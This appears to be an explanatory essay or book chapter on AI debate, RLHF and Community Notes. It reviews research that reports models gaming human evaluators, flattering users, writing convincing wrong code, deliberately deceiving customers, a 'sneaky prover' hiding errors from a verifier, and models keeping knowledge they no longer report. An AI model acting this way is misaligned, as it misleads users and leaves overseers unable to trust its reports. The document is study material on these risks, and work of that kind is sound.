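The advisers in those experiments argued unopposed, so a listener who heard a wrong answer had to find the mistake alone. Debate gives that job to a second AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly:

1. Two AIs see a question, and each gives an answer.
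2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Once trained, the AI can answer questions without a debate. Both AIs may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. In most experiments, however, researchers assign one AI the wrong answer to see whether the honest one wins.

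The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an AI trained to win will learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues called for experiments to test the claim. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, an opponent protects even a naive listener, but the model assumes that speakers cannot say anything false. Both sides in an AI debate can make false claims, so the judge has to work out which of them is lying.

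### Narrowing a dispute to one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 19 primes between 1 and 64, when there are 18. The judge has time to test one number but not all 64. Alice must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left for the judge to test.

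| Range in dispute | How Alice divides her count | Half that Bob challenges | True count in that half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 | 7 |
| 33–64 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 | 3 |
| 49–64 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 | 49–56 | 1 |
| 49–56 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 | 49–52 | 0 |
| 49–52 | 0 in 49–50, 1 in 51–52 | 51–52 | 0 |
| 51–52 | 51 is prime, 52 is not | 51 | 0 |

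The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and Alice loses. Her figures for the two halves have to add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too, though she can choose where to put the error. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge.

Each doubling of the range adds only one round, so a dispute about a trillion numbers takes about 40 rounds. The judge still does nothing harder than addition and one test at the end. But the scheme's weak point is that Bob has to know which half is wrong.

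Disputes in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument about the two places, but if both debaters chose their best reply each time, that line is good evidence about the rest.

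### Weak judges and powerful debaters

The idea resembles an interactive proof in computer science, in which a verifier with little computing power tests the claims of a much more powerful prover. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two pens that look identical to her, and a friend claims that they are different colours. She shows him the pens, puts them behind her back, where she may or may not swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. If he can see a difference, he will always be right. If he is bluffing, he has a 50% chance of being right each time and about one chance in a thousand of being right ten times in a row, so she can test his claim without seeing the colours herself.

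A judge limited to quick calculations can check an answer that comes with a short proof. Debate adds a second prover to oppose the first. Irving and colleagues proved that, in principle, the same judge can then settle any question that a computer could answer using a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation took, if the debate has enough rounds. One example is the best move in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A novice can't recognise that move, but she can watch two expert programs play the game out and count the score.

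The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who never gets the final check wrong. Later work relaxes these assumptions. In the 2018 scheme, the honest debater might need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a version in which the honest debater needs far fewer steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many, but the debaters have to write out in full an argument that people can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for an imperfect judge by using two error rates, one for how often a check lets a false claim through and one for how often people carry out a check incorrectly.

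### Debate compared with a single adviser

In the first experiment, in 2018, an AI judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. The debaters could not fake a pixel, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

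Human judges have since heard debates in ordinary language. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, using cited sources, and the judge could question them. In another 448, a single GPT-4o argued for an answer that was right about half the time, an arrangement researchers call consultancy.

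The last two rows of the table, which separate right advisers from wrong ones, are calculated from the study's more detailed figures.

| What the judge heard | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

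Debate clearly did better than a single adviser whose side was chosen by coin toss. But an adviser arguing for the right answer did 14 points better than debate, because nobody was arguing against it. On these figures, a listener is better off with a single adviser if it argues for the right answer more than about 70% of the time. Debate protects against a bad adviser, so it is most useful to people who have no idea how far to trust the AI.

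The single advisers also had a truth advantage. Advisers who were right changed the minds of 75% of the people who had started out wrong, while advisers who were wrong changed the minds of 51% of those who had started out right. As in the quiz experiment with Claude, accuracy still fell slightly because more people started out right than wrong.

The benefit also varied between groups. Judges with mainstream views had a final accuracy 15 points higher with debate than with a single adviser. Sceptics' final accuracy was 4.7 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

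Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested newer debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The study had 507 participants across five conditions and covered little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser.

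The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages also imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy is weak evidence. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence, and it fits the COVID-19 results.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions. Several tricks had helped dishonest debaters, and Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules to stop them. One trick was paltering, or misleading with true statements, which left an honest debater who could only challenge individual claims with nothing to attack. The new rules also let her dispute which answer the claims supported. Another trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, the rules let the opponent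 ask a copy of the debater, saved when the statement was made, what the statement meant.

The researchers had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

For example, a quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime, even when nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which. If he guesses, he has roughly a 50% chance of choosing the right half. If each round splits the chosen half again, his chance of having guessed right every time is about one in a thousand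 after ten rounds.

Bob can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the two cases look almost the same to the judge. Liars can win through obfuscation if she trusts long arguments, or by casting vague doubt on honest debaters' arguments if she distrusts long ones.

Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They defended the false answer with a related claim that might well be true, then defended that claim in the same way, and so on. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

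Writing out every step for someone to check would solve the problem but is often impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that reasoning that is short for an AI can become far too long when written in a form that people can judge.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task so he no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. She gains if she has the direction right and loses otherwise. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

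Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps, all of which must be true, and one is false but neither of them knows which. Bob gives each step a 90% chance of being true and still rejects the conclusion, because he expects one step to fail. In a simplified version of the scoring, Alice picks a step and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the step is true and she gains 0.1, the amount by which Bob was off. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9:

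*0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0*

Alice's obfuscated argument therefore earns her nothing on average. If all ten steps are true and she knows it, she gains 0.1 whichever step she picks. The scheme rewards her for knowing something Bob has missed.

An honest Alice can count on winning only if two assumptions hold. First, she must be able to answer every smaller question that her argument raises. Second, her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance *ρ × ε* of being wrong, for some fairly small number *ρ*.

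When two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority verdict stands even if up to a sixth of all the studies are seriously flawed, and *ρ* is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold is less stable. If each step has a 10% chance of error and exactly one step is wrong every time, the conclusion always fails, so *ρ* is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed margin of victory shrinks by a factor of *ρ* with each further round.

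Bob can protect himself against a dishonest Alice without either assumption. He can keep her score close to zero on average with computing effort comparable to hers, provided she divides each claim into only a few parts. The formula for his effort contains a factor that grows from 64 for two parts to about a billion for ten. The scheme therefore rejects some true conclusions that rest on delicate arguments to avoid accepting false ones.

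These are theorems about idealised debaters. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. The theorems also assume that the human verdict in the last round is correct, so they don't apply to a judge who is easily misled.

### Biased judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how much style alone can affect a verdict. AIs debated who committed the crime in four detective stories, and 369 people each judged one debate. Some debaters used one of four manipulative styles: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated use of an early impression. The debater using the style sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

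On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, though no single style had a statistically significant effect. The average may exaggerate the usual effect of such styles, because the researchers kept only debates in which the style had changed at least one AI judge's verdict.

Rhetorical style is therefore a symmetric tool even inside a debate, and its effects should roughly cancel out if both sides use it equally well. The greater danger is in training, where debaters that win through style will learn to rely on it. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which training by debate before a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also report a more encouraging result from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where debate training produced less reward hacking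 (earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring) than standard training on an AI's feedback.

Judges in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the honest debater, who accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the honest debater always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The second pair may have been harder, which could explain the gap. Researchers can avoid this problem by having both sides write each turn at the same time and showing half the judges the reverse order.

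Several judges may do better than one, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Individual judges in the same pool reached 61.3%, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

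AI judges were less consistent. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Who can see the evidence

In many early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges in this situation, and that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker AI judges both in this situation and on tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything. On the latter tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser and did not consistently beat judges who answered alone.

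In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this pattern to mean that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than judging it better. If a single adviser leaves out the decisive passage, the judge never learns that it exists. An opponent can show it to her, but only if the opponent can read the text too. Milgrom's buyer lacked this protection when the seller picked his three best facts.

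Elasky and colleagues then tested debate with all the evidence visible. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Neither debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so this was a fairer test than one that forces a single adviser to lie half the time.

Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible, since a critic no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions can add little to the judge's own assessment.

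One critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. In theory, many rounds should help because each one narrows the dispute. But on these tasks a good critic could often point to a specific failure immediately, such as an input that made the program give the wrong output.

### Stronger and weaker debaters

A debater who is much stronger than its opponent may be able to lie in ways the opponent can't refute, so Irving and colleagues proposed using two copies of the same model. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), four different models debated 145 moral and other subjective questions before an AI judge, and each model argued both sides. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time, although it defended each position as often as its opponents did, so its skill decided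 many debates that the merits of the positions should have settled.

The researchers had first asked each model for its own opinion, several times and in different words. All four were more persuasive when they defended that opinion. The study presents this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the questions had no correct answers. It found an advantage for sincerity, which helps truth only when the model's opinion is true. The judge may also have shared the debaters' opinions, since it favoured the same position about 85% of the time, whichever debater defended it. Oddly, another AI rated the arguments models made against their own opinions as clearer and more relevant.

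Two copies of one model are equally skilled, but they also share the same mistakes, which limits how much a debate between them can help. If both believe something false, the copy defending it may have the advantage, and the copy arguing for the truth may not know the fact that would refute it. Two different models would share fewer mistakes but might not be equally skilled.

A deployer who wants to mislead people will not provide an opponent. The listener can easily provide one by asking another chatbot for the case against what she has just heard. Liu and colleagues warn that hearing both sides might not protect her from persuasive presentation. In their study, people who said they had based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons.

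## Training for approval and training for checkable answers

A debate ends with a verdict, and training then strengthens whatever won it. Developers train most chatbots with a simpler method, in which people compare answers and no opponent points out the mistakes. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes several answers to the same request.
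2. People say which answer they prefer.
3. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which learns to predict what people will prefer.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three properties of an answer: whether it is right, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how well it scores with the reward model. Training acts only on the score. Correctness, approval and score rise together as long as people can recognise right answers. When they can't, a wrong answer that looks right scores as well as a right one, so the chatbot can raise its score by making its answers look better. RLHF can therefore reward persuasion without anyone intending it, whereas researchers in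 the political experiments rewarded it on purpose.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

One known side effect of training for approval is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people comparing answers tended to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

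Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training enlarges such a preference. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

*new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states a false belief. Before RLHF, the model agrees 40% of the time and corrects the user 60% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. After RLHF, the model will agree 64% of the time with *β* = 1 and 83% of the time with *β* = 2. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7% with *β* = 2, so firm knowledge before RLHF gives some protection.

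Even if corrections score better on average, strong training can favour a few sycophantic answers that have extremely high scores.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its earlier level. But penalizing all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right, and penalizing only agreement with false beliefs requires someone to know which beliefs are false.

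### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a small Llama model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots. In the other task, a small coding model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one.

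| Task | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the trained model's answers, but the share of right answers barely changed. On the story questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. On the programming tasks, the researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a trial run had relied on a few simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote and were harder to read.

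Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found that the code for the story task had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model had received none of the story. When they gave both models the full text and switched to a newer Llama model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

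They did not repeat the human evaluations or retest the specialised reward model. The programming task had milder versions of the same fault, but they doubted that these explained most of its result. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team defended the design, arguing that real evaluators have no time to check long documents and that many companies cut texts short to save computing power.

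The defence is reasonable for the reward model, which stood in for a hurried person. It is weaker for the chatbot, because a model that cannot find the right answer can improve only by sounding right. The story results are therefore weak evidence about RLHF when the answer is available. They are more relevant to questions that neither the chatbot nor its evaluators can answer correctly.

### A shop assistant indifferent to truth

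In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that RLHF made a chatbot less truthful even when it had the facts it needed. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. In a simulated shop, the chatbot helped customers who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G, but could see only the prices. The chatbot's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unknown. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, a small model that the researchers had trained with RLHF to satisfy customers.

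| The assistant's information | Claimed that the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant's claims became much less reliable after RLHF. Suppose that half the products have the feature and that the assistant always has information showing which ones do. Before RLHF, a customer who was told that a product had the feature could be 88% sure that it did (87.5 / (87.5 + 11.8)). Afterwards she could be only 59% sure, not much better than the 50% she would have assumed without asking. Yet satisfaction rose, and more than 80% of responses got the top rating. The training rewarded immediate satisfaction, which customers expressed before they had received the product and could check the claim.

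To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its beliefs. They estimated a belief by asking the model a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave to "true". Their Bullshit Index is:

*index = 1 − |correlation between beliefs and claims|*

Suppose a model considers five statements 90% likely and five others 10% likely. If it affirms only the likely ones, the index is 0. If it also affirms three of the unlikely ones, the index is 0.5. If it affirms four from each group, its claims are unrelated to its beliefs and the index is 1. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because the index measures indifference to truth rather than dishonesty.

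RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The model's claims matched its beliefs less closely after training, though the beliefs themselves had not become much less accurate.

Paltering also became more harmful. On the study's scale of how well purchases served customers, paltering by the assistant was associated with a loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. These are only statistical associations, since nobody assigned the assistant to palter, but they suggest that a filter for false statements would miss the most harmful tactic.

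The effect may be this large only in this shop. On two other sets of tasks, the same kind of training increased each form of bullshit by less than 10%. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) also reports smaller changes. Models deceived people in 21% of test situations before training, 23% to 25% after training on examples that favoured the business, and 17% to 18% after training on examples of honesty. One model that had lied to a customer to avoid paying a refund paid it after honesty training. The training was light, so heavier training might change the rate more in either direction.

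### Helpful and sneaky provers

Another kind of training rewards answers that are both right and easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used it on school mathematics problems with known answers. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, judges them. Each round has these steps:

1. The verifier learns from a mixture of right and wrong solutions to score the right ones higher.
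2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for solutions that are right and convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convince it.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the mixture, and the next round starts with a fresh verifier, which learns to see through the latest tricks.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that five times 9 is 36, which anyone can catch. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Each multiplication was now correct, so a reader had to go back to the question to find the mistake.

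As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find a wrong solution that fooled the verifier. The method worked when the prover had used roughly 60 to 1,000 times as much computing power in its initial training as the verifier. At a ratio of 10,000, training became unstable and the solutions turned into gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

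### What the training did for human checkers

The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only to get the right answer had made its solutions long and hard to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors. The game avoided this problem, and over its rounds people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they did as well with these as with solutions the model wrote before training. No one had taught the prover what people find clear, so what helped a weak AI check a solution apparently helped people too.

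The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained for right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems and the other model 80%.

In a small pilot, the sneaky prover's solutions seemed to get harder for people to judge. The ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result. If the result holds, the method could help manipulators as well as truth-seekers, because the helpful and sneaky provers are one model with different instructions, and whoever deploys it could ask for either kind of solution. The verifier is the part that favours truth, and it protects only people who use it.

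Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. This resembles RLHF, with the verifier as the reward model. Against the weaker verifiers, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%. Repeated rounds generally delayed this decline, and with some larger verifiers it didn't occur during the run, but the researchers found no clear sign that this version helped people judge the solutions.

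### Later versions of the game

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had lost accuracy by using the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Kim and Lee split these tasks between two models. The solver works out the answer, and the translator rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. With small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of Kirchner and colleagues' original game.

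That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since the original game had reduced accuracy far less at OpenAI. Kim and Lee point out that their version of the game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test the translations on people. A faithful translator also keeps the solver's mistakes, so the verifier still has to reject a wrong answer with a tidy explanation.

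In the original game, the verifier sees one solution and cannot ask about it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* also finds important theoretical limitations in this form of the game. Kirchner and colleagues expected several exchanges to work better, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tested up to twelve rounds on 198 hard science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the right answer but was made to defend a wrong one to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that had not been warned about this. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of cases, and in 9.1% when Sonnet was told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence.

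This is encouraging, since neither model had special training for the task. But a verifier that rejected everything would never be fooled, so these rates mean little unless we also know how often Haiku accepts right answers. A prover trained to fool Haiku might also do better than one that was only told to try.

### When a check works for only one answer

All of these games depend on ground truth during training, because someone has to know which solutions are right to teach the verifier and reward each role correctly. School mathematics problems come with answers, but nobody can supply them for questions such as whether a government should pay everyone a basic income or whether it is wrong to eat animals. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to write checkable solutions in fields with known answers will also do so in fields without them, but they trained on a single set of problems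 and did not test this.

Even programming offers limited ground truth, because tests can prove that a program has a bug but passing them does not prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what a model learns from a reward with this gap. The model reads a program and answers either "correct", which always earns *b*, or "buggy" with an input meant to make the program fail, which earns *r* if the program does fail on that input. For example, one program returns 7 for an input that should return 9, so a model that answers "buggy" and names this input earns *r*.

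Suppose the program has a bug and the model finds a working example with probability *p*. Reporting the bug earns *p × r* on average, and bluffing that the program is correct earns *b*. Honesty therefore pays better if

*p × r > b, which is the same as p × r / b > 1.*

One coding model found a working example 73.5% of the time. If a working example and a bluff each earned a reward of 1, an honest attempt would average 0.735 and a bluff 1. The reward for a working example (*r*) therefore has to be at least about 1.36 times the reward for a bluff (*b*). Across seven sets of conditions, honesty never ended in collapse when *r* was above this threshold. But when the reward for reporting bugs was three times the threshold, two coding models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct programs buggy.

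Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the checker was real. In one logic task with the ratio at 0.95, all four runs with a real checker became less honest at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, because the model got better at proving its answers before it would have stopped producing proofs. When Bottman and Oblomkov instead rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, every run collapsed, because random rewards don't increase as the proofs improve.

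After one such collapse, a simple statistical test of the model's internal activity could still identify the true answer, as if the model had kept the knowledge but stopped reporting it. This fits the finding about the shop assistant. However, the researchers had fitted their test to the same task before training. When Wen and colleagues tried a more general deception test on their own model, it did little better than chance.

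### Fields with quick feedback

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argues that which fields AI speeds up depends on the feedback available. Developers have used automatic checks to train models to do mathematics and programming very well. Philosophy, long-term strategy and even economics have no quick and easy way to measure success, and Dai thinks AI has helped little there. For example, Dai says an AI can think at length about a paper in an unfamiliar field, but its judgment of whether the conclusions are reasonable still isn't trustworthy.

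On this account, manipulation is like mathematics in that developers can check the results quickly. A developer can find out within minutes whether a person liked an answer or changed their mind, and can train on the result, but may never learn whether that person now has a better view of a moral question. Dai expects developers to extend training with automatic checks to the hard sciences and other fields where it works, while the rest fall behind. Dai's remaining hope is that this approach will stall outside mathematics and programming, and that whatever replaces it will produce AI that reasons at least as well as people do when quick feedback is unavailable.

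One reply is that LLM reasoning will improve in general. LLMs lag behind people in metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking, but they are getting better at it, and developers are pursuing several ways to speed this up. Better metacognition could well help, since rechecking each step is as useful in economics as in algebra. But developers would have to distinguish real self-correction from text that only looks careful. On questions without known answers, they might have to return to RLHF and ask people which text seems more careful.

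Another participant in the discussion thought that the largest part of helping a society understand things may be getting more people to try to see them accurately. On this view, most of the practical work is checking where a claim came from, what evidence it depends on and what the best arguments on each side are. Much of this has known answers even when the larger question does not. For example, a quotation can be checked against its source whether the subject is tax or free will, so developers could train models to get such details right. That would make fabrication easier to catch but would do less about paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

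## Community Notes and AI-written notes

Volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, already do much of this practical checking. In a programme called Community Notes, they write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted or tried similar systems.

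X uses a bridging algorithm, which shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear.

### How the algorithm scores a note

X's software treats the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. It predicts each person's rating of each note with a formula that Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) set out in *Gaming Consensus*:

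*predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

The rater term reflects how generously that person usually rates. The product of the viewpoints is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term reflects how helpful people find the note after the formula adjusts for their generosity and their politics.

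The software has no data on anyone's politics. It finds the values that best fit all the ratings, so people who have rated the same notes alike get similar viewpoints. In practice, negative viewpoints correspond to the left and positive ones to the right. A note can appear only if its own term is at least 0.40, the threshold given in *Birdwatch* (2022), the original description of the system.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the overall mean and the rater term add up to 0.3 for every rater, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

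| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the +1 camp | 90, all helpful | 20, of which 16 helpful |
| Ratings from the −1 camp | 10, none helpful | 20, of which 16 helpful |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For the partisan note, the average rating is 1 in one camp and 0 in the other, so the formula has to satisfy two equations:

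*1 = 0.3 + note term + note's viewpoint*

*0 = 0.3 + note term − note's viewpoint*

The solution is a note term of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.5. The note fails even though 90% of its raters liked it, because the formula attributes most of their support to shared politics. The bridging note averages 0.8 in both camps, so its viewpoint is 0 and its note term is 0.5, and it passes. In this example, the note term is the mean of the two camps' average ratings minus the baseline of 0.3, regardless of the camps' sizes.

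The real system also pulls every note term towards zero, which makes it harder for a note with few ratings to pass. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this is like adding about nine neutral ratings to each note. With this adjustment, the bridging note scores 0.41 and the partisan note 0.18. The partisan note would still score 0.18 with 900 supporters from the same camp. But the bridging note would score only 0.38 if it had 30 ratings in the same proportions, and X would not show it.

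Many real notes are in that position. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had met every other condition of the core formula but scored below 0.40. About a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Of those old enough to judge, 69% received no ratings after their third day.

### Agreement as a stand-in for truth

The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true. The hope is that a misleading note will annoy some raters, and that people with opposite politics will seldom approve the same falsehood. Milgrom and Roberts's model also relies on opposed interests, but in that model an objector has to prove the truth, whereas a Community Notes rater can reject an accurate note without proving anything.

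Approval from both left and right doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Both sides may share a misconception, as people did about the helium balloon in the accelerating car. They may also share an interest that has nothing to do with politics. X represents each person's viewpoint with a single number, which *Two Fault Lines* (2026) says is meant to stop the software from fitting noise. If left-wing and right-wing owners of the same cryptocurrency approved a misleading note defending it, the software would count this as agreement between opponents.

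The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), most of whom run the programme at X, cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Vaccines are covered by good official sources, so the figure may not hold for disputes about elections or wars.

Notes also reduce sharing once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. In the second study, notes also roughly doubled the odds that people would delete their own misleading posts.

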